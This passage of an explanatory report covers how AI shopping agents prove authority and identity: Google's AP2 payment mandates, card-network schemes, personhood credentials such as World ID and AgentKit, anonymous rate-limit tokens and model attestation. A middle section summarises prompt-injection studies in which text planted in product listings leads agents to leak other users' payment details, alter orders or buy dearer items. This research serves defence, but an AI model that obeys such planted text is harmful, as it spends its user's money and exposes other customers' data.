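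This scheme suits a delegation less well than a residence credential. It protects Alice's privacy only if many other people's credentials are on the same list. If she published a list for her own three delegations, every request for it would be about her. A wallet provider could combine thousands of customers' delegations in one list, because the W3C standard allows someone other than the credential's issuer to publish it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Protocol Schemas* include an older version of this kind of list for KYA-OS delegations.

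Stored lists also delay cancellation, as stored key directories do in Web Bot Auth. For a single ticket, it would be simpler for Alice to sign a delegation that expires that evening and leave out the status entry.

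## Agent payments: proof of what the buyer agreed to

If Alice pays for her ticket by card, the rail company, her bank and the card network all need proof that she agreed to the payment. A mandate is a signed record of what a buyer allowed an agent to buy or pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines such mandates in detail. Visa and Mastercard have schemes that cover other parts of the problem.

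### Who runs AP2

Google announced AP2, a payment protocol for AI agents, in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026, Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the buyer is away. Researchers were still testing that version in September.

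Representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing specifications for agent payments. The group will start from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard, but it still has to evaluate and develop both, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. AP2 has influential backers, but it is still a draft and not yet a FIDO standard.

There is little sign that ordinary shops use AP2. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for a complete public deployment to test, found none, and built their own. But *AP2 Mandates*, part of the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for agent shopping, explains how a shop can advertise that it accepts AP2 mandates.

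### Two mandates and one order

The first version of AP2 had intent, cart and payment mandates, and some security papers still use those names. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. Each can be closed, covering one finished order, or open, setting limits for an order that does not exist yet.

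Three roles matter besides the seller and the assistant. The credential provider, which for Alice could be her digital wallet company, supplies the means of payment. The payment processor handles the charge for the rail company. The trusted surface is a screen that shows Alice what she is about to approve, and it must run on ordinary software without a language model.

| Mandate | Who signs | Main contents | Who checks it |
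|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout, Alice present | Alice's key or Company A's key | The order as the rail company signed it, and a fingerprint of that order | Rail company |
| Closed Payment, Alice present | The same key | The same fingerprint, the payee, the amount and the card | Wallet company, card network, payment processor |
| Open Checkout, Alice away | Alice's key or Company A's key, in advance | Acceptable items and sellers, the assistant's public key | Rail company |
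| Open Payment, Alice away | The same key, in advance | Limits on amount and payee, the assistant's public key | Wallet company, card network, payment processor |
| Both closed mandates, Alice away | The assistant's key | As for the closed mandates above, with a fingerprint of the open one | As above |

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign the mandates, with Alice's key or with Company A's. In the first, an issuer such as a bank gives Alice a verifiable credential, and her wallet signs with her key. A seller needs to trust the issuer but not each agent company. In the second, Company A shows Alice the details on its own trusted surface and signs with a key on its servers. This needs no credential, but the proof that Alice agreed is Company A's statement that she did. Company A must keep its signing key out of the assistant's reach.

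### Alice approves the seat

Suppose that Alice is at her phone when the assistant finds the 95-euro seat. AP2's *Flow Examples* give this order of events:

1. The rail company writes up the order and signs it with its own key.
2. The assistant gets a list of Alice's payment methods from the wallet company and picks a card.
3. The assistant drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
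4. Alice reads the details and confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint. The surface signs both mandates.
5. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet company, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the rail company, which compares the mandate with the current order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The processor and the rail company then issue signed receipts.

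A hash, the kind of fingerprint that selective disclosure also uses, links the payment to the order. Software computes it from the rail company's signed order and includes it as `checkout_hash` in the Checkout Mandate and as `transaction_id` in the Payment Mandate. If the rail company changed the price to 115 euros after Alice approved, the new order would have a different hash and match neither mandate. For the same reason, a thief who copied the Payment Mandate couldn't attach it to another order.

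AP2 requires a signature method that adds randomness each time, so identical orders produce different hashes. This stops anyone at the card network from guessing the order by trying every likely ticket.

### Alice gives authority in advance

Now suppose that the train is full and Alice goes to bed. She wants the assistant to buy one ticket for 120 euros or less if a seat comes free before six in the morning. The assistant has to repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she approves two open mandates. Leaving out technical details, the payment half might look like this:

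```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 12000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "rail", "name": "Rail Company" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
  ],
  "cnf": "the assistant's public key",
  "exp": 1796536800
}
```

The maximum is in cents. The `payment.reference` line contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, which ties the two halves together, and `cnf` names the only key that may use them. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets the open Checkout Mandate list acceptable sellers and items. Items must be listed by code, so "a seat on the Friday train" must first be converted into a list of the rail company's fare codes.

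At three o'clock a 95-euro seat appears. The rail company signs the order, and the assistant signs both closed mandates with its own key while Alice sleeps. The rail company confirms that the seat is on Alice's list, and the wallet company confirms that 95 euros is under her 120-euro limit. The rail company does not check the limit, which is unusual among the schemes so far and good for Alice, because a seller who knew that she would pay 120 euros might stop offering her seats at 95.

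A company that does not understand a limit must treat it as violated. It can then return an error that brings Alice back to approve the order herself. Companies can still misread a limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50 dollars. A programmer who copied that style would write Alice's limit of 120 euros as 120.00, which another company's software might read as 120 cents, or 1.20 euros.

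Blackburn and colleagues' worry about simultaneous purchases also applies. If Alice had also allowed a coach company, the assistant could use the open mandates with both companies at once. AP2 forbids the assistant to sign a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but a compromised assistant may ignore this rule. The wallet company is better placed to notice because both payments pass through it. However, AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* say only that it may reject overlapping mandates, so Alice depends on her wallet company choosing to do so.

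### What each party learns about Alice

The rail company sees the order and the relevant part of the open Checkout Mandate. If Alice had also allowed two other railways, the assistant should show only the entry for this one, and her wallet can add decoy fingerprints to hide how many she allowed. The wallet company, the card network and the processor see the seller, the amount, the card and the hash of the order, but not the list of items.

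This separation is incomplete. AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a company that runs a payment rail and also processes its payments could see the payment limits too. The shared hash is meant to let people join the two halves in a dispute, but any two companies that exchanged records could join them at other times. AP2 leaves the rules for such exchanges to the companies' contracts. The Payment Mandate also has an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collects, with no fixed list of what these may include.

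Company A learns the most because its assistant receives Alice's request in her own words, the offers it turned down, both mandates and both receipts. The assistant should not receive her full card number. In AP2's example wallet credential, the wallet reveals the last four digits, the card network and an identifier.

### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The agent signs its requests to the merchant in the format Web Bot Auth uses, so the merchant can tell a known shopping agent from a bot using its name. The signature alone doesn't prove that Alice agreed to spend up to 120 euros. A rail company could use the signed request to recognise the assistant and an AP2 mandate to check the purchase.

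Mastercard's programme for payments by agents, Agent Pay, is accompanied by a signed record called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard contributed this record to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. Google helped to develop Verifiable Intent, which is compatible with AP2. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes Verifiable Intent as a record of what an agent was instructed to do and when. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 coordinates agents, merchants, wallets and payment companies around the user's authorization.

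Of the five questions that the rail company might ask, AP2 is best at answering the third, what Alice allowed, and the fifth, whether this is the exact order that somebody signed. It answers the second only through the card or wallet account, which is usually enough for the rail company to get paid. Its answer to the first depends on who signs the mandates. If Company A signs them, they name Company A, but if Alice's wallet signs them, they may identify the assistant only by its key. Verifiable Intent is strongest on the third question, and Visa's signature is strongest on the first.

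None of these payment schemes proves which model is behind the agent. Neither AP2 mandate has a field for the model, nor does the format Visa's scheme is built on. The Paypers' description of Verifiable Intent covers the agent's instructions, which would be the same whichever lab's model received them.

### How a hijacked agent gets a genuine mandate

An attacker can hide instructions for an agent in a product description, a technique called indirect prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the data it is reading as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The attacker doesn't need Alice's key or the assistant's, because if the text leads the model to choose the wrong ticket, ordinary software drafts a mandate for that ticket and the right key signs it.

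According to AP2's security page, preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates are supposed to contain the damage, because companies outside the agent's control check them against the limits the user set.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first injection tests of an AP2 agent. They built a shopping assistant on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. Without an attack, it never prioritized an irrelevant product in ten trials, though the model was slightly unstable in one. When a product description contained an instruction to rank that product first, the assistant did so in all ten trials. In a second test, a malicious user tried to get other customers' payment details, and the assistant disclosed some in two of ten trials. Ten trials of one shopping task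 show that the attack is possible but are little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger study on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They put the malicious text in listings, since an honest shopper facing a dishonest seller is the likelier case:

| What the planted text did | Trials | Success |
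|---|---|---|
| Told the assistant to fetch another user's payment methods | 50 | 90% |
| Told it to alter the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price | 50 | 56% |
| Made a false claim about stock or product lines, so that it chose a dearer product | 90 | 73.3% |

The researchers improved the wording of the first two attacks over three rounds against an undefended assistant. The earliest versions succeeded 32% and 14% of the time. The sample code also uses small, cheap models. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can do to a weak configuration.

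The first attack reveals a fault in the sample wallet service more than in the mandates. The assistant asks for payment methods before any mandate exists, so no limit applies yet, and the service accepted whatever email address the assistant supplied. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet company could stop this by looking up only the logged-in user's account. They reported the leak to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

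The third attack is harder to stop because the planted text contains no instruction that a model could learn to refuse. Suppose the assistant compares the rail company's offers with a reseller's. The reseller's page falsely states that the railway has withdrawn its standard fare and that a 118-euro flexible ticket replaces it. If the notice were true, an honest agent might well act on it. Across seventeen versions of Google's models, attacks of this kind succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. They succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often resisted by proposing to check the claim with the seller first. Models can evidently learn to do this, but AP2 cannot require it, and a seller cannot tell from a mandate which model it is dealing with.

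Google's own consumer assistant rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. The samples are small, but a control page without the claim never changed its recommendation.

### What limits and fresh approvals catch

Google's sample code includes two shopping agents, and the one for buyers who are present leaves the list of limits empty. The other sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. Louck and colleagues checked how these two limits would have handled successful attacks on 27 models:

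| Result of the attack | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to another payee | 634 | The payee list refuses all |
| Price rises above the listing | 534 | A maximum at the requested price refuses all |
| Extra item, same total | 597 | The maximum accepts all |
| Dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum refuses all, a generous one does not |

AP2's list of acceptable items ought to catch the third kind, since it rejects any order containing an item not covered by the user's list, but Louck and colleagues ran only the payee and amount checks here. Alice's mandate would block the reseller's flexible ticket anyway, because it names the rail company as the only payee. If she allowed resellers too, an exact list of items could still keep that ticket out. But the more exactly she specifies the ticket, the less the assistant can decide, and she would have to know the right fare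 codes before going to bed. The assistant also drafts the list, so a manipulated assistant could put the wrong ticket on it, and Alice might not notice.

Alice's presence helps less than one might expect. The trusted surface would accurately show her a flexible ticket for 118 euros, but not the 95-euro seat that the assistant had ignored, so she might approve the purchase believing that nothing cheaper was left.

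Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user for confirmation whenever it picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that fits the request. In one test, this rule flagged all 68 manipulated orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that set no budget, but none of the 8 that set one. They conclude that stating a budget prevents these unnecessary interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too generous, because the rule treats a budget as consent to spend up to it. If Alice had allowed resellers, the 118-euro ticket would go through under her 120-euro limit without confirmation.

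The seller or the bank can also demand a fresh approval. A seller that is unsure what Alice wants can call her back, and a bank can send a challenge to her banking app, as it does now for some online card payments. These checks work if she reads what she approves, but she left the purchase to an assistant to avoid them.

### Reusing a valid mandate

A thief can also reuse a mandate that the agent has already signed. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. Agents often retry failed requests and run tasks in parallel, and developers' logs may contain copies of mandates, so the same mandate can arrive twice without anyone intending fraud. It might also reach a seller it wasn't meant for.

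They simulated such attacks against a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates, then added two checks. The first compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with a hash inside the mandate. The second records a one-time number and rejects it if it is used again.

| Verifier | Same mandate sent twice | Mandate moved to another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
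| With the context check | Accepted | Refused |
| With the one-time number | Refused | Accepted |
| With both | Refused | Refused |

The verifier stopped every attack with both checks and none without them. This result follows from the design, since a verifier that doesn't look for repeats can't find them. The more informative result is the processing time, about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. Remembering one-time numbers for a minute or so takes only megabytes of memory, which is practical for a large payment company.

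Lan and colleagues examined AP2 before version 0.2. That version ties every closed mandate to one order and payee, but whether a second use of a mandate will be refused is less settled, as the coach company example shows. Aviv and colleagues found 48 threats in version 0.2, rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment, and built demonstrations covering all eight. Lan and colleagues state that their checks cannot help when a manipulated agent obtains a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

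### Who pays when something goes wrong

AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability principles, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. It does not assign liability itself, so the card network's rules, the parties' contracts and the law decide who bears the loss. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the order, checks that both mandates contain it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. The specification leaves open how long companies must keep these records and how a bank should obtain the Checkout Mandate, which only the seller and the agent are expected to hold.

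The evidence would help much more in some disputes than in others. Suppose the assistant bought a seat for 180 euros when Alice's open mandate set a limit of 120. The mandate and the receipt would together show that the assistant had overspent. The fault would lie at least partly with the wallet company, because AP2 requires it to check the limit before it releases a payment token.

Suppose Alice's open mandates had also allowed the reseller and its flexible ticket, and the assistant had bought that ticket for 118 euros. The signatures would be valid and the purchase would be within Alice's limits, so the records would favour the reseller. The false notice that misled the assistant need not appear in either mandate. Alice would have to find it in Company A's logs, if Company A kept them, and then argue that the reseller had deceived her.

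Alice might also say that she never approved anything. If her wallet signed the mandates, she would have to explain how someone else used her key. If Company A signed them, the bank would have only Company A's word that she tapped the button, and Company A might have to bear the loss if she had not.

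## Proof of personhood: showing that a human is there without naming them

A proof that names Alice to one service can help others piece together her life. In her December 2026 essay, Flanagan imagines using an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to find a new contract before her current clients know she is looking. She might also ask it to find affordable housing, manage a medical condition, or work out whether she can afford to retire. Each service would handle one errand, but if they all received the same identifier for the person behind the agent, anyone who compared their records could link the errands.

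Data brokers already do this with web browsing. Flanagan thinks agents could make it worse, because an agent's requests may reveal its user's goal, the limits they set, and the decisions they were willing to delegate. She also warns that although services can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, the information they exchange to establish trust may reveal who the user is. Alice's customer number in a token could identify her, and so could a signing key that only she uses. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one person for this reason.

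Proof of personhood is evidence that a real human is behind a request, usually with a way to count that human only once. Often a service needs this but doesn't need a name. Suppose the rail company releases 500 seats at 19 euros and wants to sell each customer only one. It has to know that the buyers are 500 different people, but not who they are.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a proof should do. Its 32 authors worked at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, at universities and at nonprofits. The paper starts from the premise that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. A credential that can be obtained only through an offline step and cannot be forged is therefore evidence that a human holds it.

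They set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The person then appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. For Alice it might work like this:

1. She shows an issuer, perhaps a government office, evidence that involved a real-world step. A passport would do even if she sends it online, because she once went through in-person checks to get it.
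2. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before, and issues one to her phone. It keeps as little information about her as possible.
3. The rail company asks for proof. Her phone sends a pseudonym for this company and a zero-knowledge proof that a valid credential lies behind it.
4. The rail company checks the proof and looks up whether it has already sold a cheap seat to that pseudonym.
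5. After some time the credential expires or the issuer repeats its check, which limits use by anyone other than Alice.

A common way to make the pseudonyms is for the phone to keep a secret number *s* and to compute a hash *H* of *s* and the service's name:

- for the rail company, *H*(*s*, rail.example)
- for a hotel, *H*(*s*, hotel.example)

The rail company gets the same value every time, so it can enforce its limit. The hotel gets a different value, and nobody without *s* can tell that the two values belong to one person. Ordinary selective disclosure does not prevent such linking, because the issuer's signature looks the same wherever Alice shows it.

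The protection covers only the credential. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can still recognise people by their browsers and other traces. The rail company can also link everything Alice does there under her pseudonym.

The limit applies separately to each issuer. Adler and colleagues worry that a single issuer would have too much power over people, and that unlimited credentials would not restrict anyone. They favour several issuers, each giving a person one credential. If the rail company accepts four issuers and allows one cheap seat per credential, a determined person can get four seats. That is acceptable for a ticket offer, but it would be a poor basis for an election, because one person could vote several times.

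The issuer doesn't need biometrics. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could give a credential to every holder of a tax number, and mention that British Columbia already issues something similar. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind, World (formerly Worldcoin), uses the eye instead of a passport. The company was co-founded by Sam Altman, who also heads OpenAI. Adler and colleagues, who state that they do not endorse it, cite 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Snow (2026) reports 18 million by March 2026 in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a railway that required World ID would turn away nearly all its customers. Axios also reports, in *Sam Altman's "proof of human"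 company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to join.

To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a device the size of a football that photographs the irises. Fortune (2025) reported plans for self-service Orbs in British shops. The scan produces a credential called World ID, which Biometric Update describes as stored in encrypted pieces across a computer network. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that there is no central database of individuals and that the company cannot read the identities it encrypts.

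When the user later proves that they are human, World uses Semaphore, which World DAO describes as an anonymous set-membership protocol. The user's phone proves that one entry on the list of enrolled people is its own without showing which one. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, the April 2026 version of World ID makes a separate proof for each service. Each proof includes a nullifier, a one-time value specific to that service, so two services cannot match their records. The phone's camera can also check that the person holding the phone is the one who enrolled.

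In October 2026 the video-call company Zoom and several financial firms adopted World's technology. Nusca reports that a blue badge on a Zoom call signals that the person is human and is who they claim to be. The second claim goes beyond proof of personhood because it identifies the person.

Regulators have objected mainly to the enrolment. Worldcoin gave people small amounts of its cryptocurrency for a scan. The Conversation reported that critics called this bribery for highly sensitive data, and that Kenya suspended the project. Snow writes that the company recruited heavily in the Global South and that at least ten countries have banned or investigated it. Adler and colleagues note that governments restricting the data collection said it broke local laws, and that some later lifted their restrictions.

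Encryption answers only part of the objection. To give each person only one ID, World has to compare every new iris with the earlier ones, so data derived from each scan must be stored somewhere. If that data leaks, people can't change their irises as they could a password.

### AgentKit

In March 2026 World released AgentKit, which lets a person with a World ID register one or more agents under that ID. The search service Exa accepts AgentKit, and Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes the exchange in detail. Exa normally charges agents through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments, but gives each verified human 100 free requests a month.

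1. Alice registers her assistant once, confirming with World's app. A public registry called AgentBook, which runs on World's blockchain, records the assistant's wallet address. The wallet here is a pair of keys for cryptocurrency payments.
2. The assistant sends Exa a search request. Exa replies that payment is due and includes a challenge.
3. The assistant signs the challenge with its wallet key and sends the request again.
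4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet address in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number called a `humanId`.
5. Exa checks how many free requests this human has left. It then answers the search or asks for payment.

If Alice registers ten assistants, they share one allowance. An unregistered agent can still pay. In June 2026 Unchained reported a test in which World offered 500 hats to agents with verified humans behind them, one hat per human. Buyers in four countries claimed them all, and nobody got a second one by using extra agents. The shop also needed a shipping address for each hat.

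AgentKit looks well suited to both the hat sale and the rail company's similar 19-euro offer. Its privacy is weaker than World's description suggests. Snow reports World's promise that an agent can prove a unique person is behind it without revealing who. In Exa's version, though, Alice proves she is human when she registers the assistant, which afterwards sends only a wallet signature. Any other service that looks up the same wallet would presumably find the same `humanId`. Using a separate wallet for each site would not solve this, because Exa can count all of Alice's assistants together only if they lead to the same `humanId`.

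The `humanId` appears to be a single pseudonym for all services, which is what Adler and colleagues wanted to avoid. If Alice used AgentKit for Flanagan's errands, the housing site and the pension calculator could compare `humanId`s and discover that they had the same visitor. The one-time nullifiers in World ID do not prevent this if the registry returns the same `humanId` to every service.

Exa's checks establish only that some human registered the agent, not what the agent may do. The rail company would learn nothing from such checks about Alice's limit of 120 euros. Tiago Sada, a senior executive at the company behind World, is therefore too generous when he compares AgentKit to giving an agent power of attorney, as Niels (2026) reports in *World AgentKit Explained*.

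### Limiting requests without recognising anyone

Many sites need to stop any one visitor from sending a hundred thousand requests, but don't need to know that the visitor is human. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a limit works if it depends on something an attacker can't easily get in large numbers, such as phone numbers, paid subscriptions, or accounts in good standing.

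Agents make such limits more urgent, because a site that recognises only Company A's signature cannot block just one of its customers. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) rejects the obvious remedy of extending Web Bot Auth signatures to individual users, because of the risk to their privacy. It proposes building on Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol for anonymous tokens. Company A would set each customer's allowance, and an issuer would sign the tokens:

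1. Alice logs in to Company A, which allows her, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. Her software picks a random string *k*, disguises it mathematically, and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised string without seeing *k*. This is called a blind signature.
4. Her software removes the disguise and is left with a valid signature σ on *k*. The token is the pair (*k*, σ).
5. The assistant sends the token to the rail company, which checks σ and makes sure that it has never seen *k* before.

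The issuer never saw *k*, so it cannot tell whose token the rail company received. However, the person stays anonymous only if Company A cannot see inside the software that holds the tokens. If Company A runs the assistant on its own servers, it knows which customer sent each request, even if the tokens hide this from others.

Cloudflare lists three problems with using simple tokens for agents. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for a thousand requests. A user cannot safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare the tokens they receive. And a site cannot cancel tokens that an attacker already holds.

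Two newer designs address different parts of this problem. In Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a credential contains a random string and a counter *C*. At each visit, Alice's software proves in zero knowledge that *C* is high enough, because a site that could read *C* could give her an unusual number and recognise her by it later. The site then issues a replacement with a new string and an adjusted counter. It can raise the counter of a well-behaved visitor or refuse to issue a replacement. However, the assistant has to finish one request before it can start the next.

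Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) allow many requests at once, up to a fixed number, and let Alice use one credential at several sites without the sites being able to link her visits. In the basic versions of both designs, a site needs the issuer's private key to check a credential, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

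| Proof | What the rail company receives | Can it recognise Alice later? | Can it shut her out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym for this company | Yes, but other services cannot | Yes, unless she has a credential from another issuer that it accepts |
| AgentKit, as Exa uses it | A wallet address and a `humanId` | Yes, and other services probably can too | Yes |
| Privacy Pass token | A random string and a signature | No | No, she can spend her remaining tokens |
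| ACT credential | Proof that a hidden balance is high enough | No | Yes, until she gets a new credential |

Privacy Pass is already widely used. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a set of notes on a Cloudflare post, reports that Cloudflare has run it since 2019 and that it handles billions of tokens a day. According to Mozilla, Apple uses it for Private Relay, Chrome to hide IP addresses, and the search engine Kagi for private searches. But in these systems a few companies agreed beforehand on who issues tokens and who accepts them. An agent that visits any website on its user's behalf can't rely on such an agreement.

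Apple also offers tokens to ordinary websites, based on device attestation, in which the manufacturer vouches for the device and its software. Mozilla objects that this would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few vendors. According to sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare proposes a similar test, which is whether anyone in the world can build their own device or browser and still get access.

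Mozilla's proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), came out of a May 2026 workshop with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. A site where Alice is a customer, such as her newspaper, gives her browser a few anonymous endorsements. At the rail company, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, which rises or falls with her behaviour. The rail company learns that one of the sites it trusts endorsed her, but not which. Mozilla chose to hide the site because an endorsement from a patients' forum, for example, would by itself reveal a lot about her.

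PACT lets agents gain access in two ways. Alice's assistant can carry her credential, but she loses access if it misbehaves. Alternatively, Company A can endorse its own agents, and each site can decide whether to trust those endorsements. Because the rail company cannot tell a strong endorser from a weak one, it has to give all newcomers the access it would give the weakest. The design is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs rigorous security analysis.

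### Sold, borrowed and coerced credentials

An attacker can get past any of these systems without breaking the cryptography by paying a real person to pass the check. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge wherever a service lets one credential verify many accounts. People would verify accounts and hand them to AI systems, much as bots now send picture puzzles to human workers who solve them for a fraction of a cent. Adler and colleagues also cite an estimate that illicit account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a range wide enough to suggest that the trade is poorly understood.

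A limit per credential makes cheating more expensive but doesn't end it. A ticket tout who wants 300 of the 500 cheap seats would have to pay about 300 people. That may deter someone hoping to make a few euros on each seat, but not someone selling concert tickets at ten times their price.

Frequent re-authentication makes it harder to lend a credential. World's face check, for example, stops someone who has only borrowed or stolen a phone. Agents weaken this defence, because a user won't be at the camera when their assistant buys a ticket at three in the morning. In AgentKit, the person confirms the registration, and the agent then signs requests with its wallet key. Someone could take money to register a stranger's agent and would pass the face check with their own face.

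Coercion is even harder to detect. An iris scan or a passport check shows that a person was there, but not that they came willingly or will control the credential afterwards. An employer or a violent partner could make someone enrol and then keep the phone that holds the credential. The victim would also lose her own allowance, and might find that the rail company had already sold a cheap seat in her name. People who enrolled because they needed the money may be especially willing to rent out their credentials, though Snow and The Conversation describe only payments for enrolling.

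Adler and colleagues observe that thieves gain little from stolen credentials if owners can quickly cancel and replace them. But if replacement is too easy, people can collect several credentials by claiming to have lost earlier ones.

The issuer might also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist, and anonymity makes this easier. Under PACT, the rail company would notice more abuse but couldn't see which endorser it came from. Mozilla proposes that browsers submit encrypted reports, from which sites could calculate a score for each endorser without learning about individual visitors.

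One person may run many agents without cheating. Snow recalls Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody could say how many people were behind them. Proof that several agents share one human would help count those people. It would also help against a buyer Adler and colleagues describe, who submits several low offers on an auction site under different names to make the seller doubt an item's value. But the proof connects only the agents that carry it, so the buyer could verify one agent and leave the others unverified.

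### Whom to hold responsible

If an assistant with a valid personhood proof uses a stolen card to buy 2,000 euros' worth of train tickets, the rail company knows that a human stands behind it, but not which one to pursue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that legal theories holding people liable for their agents assume that the victim can sue the person, and that a personhood credential alone does not identify anyone.

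Their main remedy is suspension. The rail company blocks the pseudonym, and the person cannot return with a new account, as they can today. This is an improvement against repeated petty abuse, where each offence earns little. But it does not recover the 2,000 euros, and it does little to deter someone who plans to commit one large fraud and leave.

Suspension can also punish the wrong person. If a planted instruction on a web page hijacks Alice's assistant, Alice loses access, and the better the system is at preventing second accounts, the harder it is for her to come back. Adler and colleagues recognise that such a system would make it easier to enforce bans for innocent mistakes, and controversial rules generally. They ask services to make their rules clear in advance, but that would not help someone whose agent broke the rules against her wishes.

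They also argue that verification could work as a signal even if it is voluntary, because people with honest intentions would verify their agents and services could become suspicious of the rest. This works only if nearly every honest person can easily get a credential. Most people have none today, so an unverified agent is not evidence of bad intent. If credentials became common, services would suspect people who lack documents or have good reasons to avoid enrolment.

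Anonymous tokens make accountability even harder. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes a way for sites to recognise wanted agent traffic and limit its rate without tying requests to a sender. The April version lists what the system cannot support, including blocklists of agents and audits of an agent's behaviour. It concludes that anonymous authentication is incompatible with controls that depend on knowing who the abuser is.

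A third idea is to hold the operator responsible. Cloudflare argues that a platform such as Company A risks its reputation when it hands out tokens, because an issuer can stop trusting a platform that hands out too many. This gives Company A a reason to police its customers. The rail company could also complain to Company A, and a contract could make Company A pay for losses.

This last arrangement seems the most practical for purchases, but it works partly because it is not fully anonymous. If Company A hosts the assistant, it can use its logs to connect the fraudulent order to a customer account, and a court could order the company to hand over the customer's name. Alice is hidden from the rail company but not from Company A, which also knows about the flat, the medical condition and the search for a new contract. An assistant running entirely on her own device would avoid this, but then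 there might be no operator with records to consult.

Adler and colleagues accept that some services will need to know who the specific person is, and that agents will probably need a fuller verification system than personhood credentials. The rail company usually needs this information at checkout, so Alice's assistant could queue anonymously for a cheap seat and supply her name or her bank's approval only when paying.

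## Model attestation: proving which model ran

At checkout, the rail company may learn Alice's name and receive payment from her bank without knowing which model picked the seat. Louck and colleagues found that false claims in product listings misled some models far more often than others, so a cautious seller or bank might ask for a fresh confirmation if one of the more easily misled models had placed the order. Company A has a simpler reason to care. It pays laboratory M for a particular model and wants to receive it, but usually can't check that it has. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the text on its way to the user.

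Model attestation is evidence about which model produced an output. Before weighing the evidence, one has to decide what counts as the same model.

### What "which model" can mean

Suppose laboratory M sells its model under the name M-Large, and Company A's assistant uses it to choose Alice's seat. The name identifies a product, so M can retrain the model and keep the name, or serve a compressed copy when its computers are busy.

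A stricter answer identifies the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A hash of the weights changes if anyone alters a single number. It also changes if M stores the numbers with fewer bits (quantization), which saves money but often slightly lowers quality. With the hash, the rail company could look up how well those exact weights resist planted instructions.

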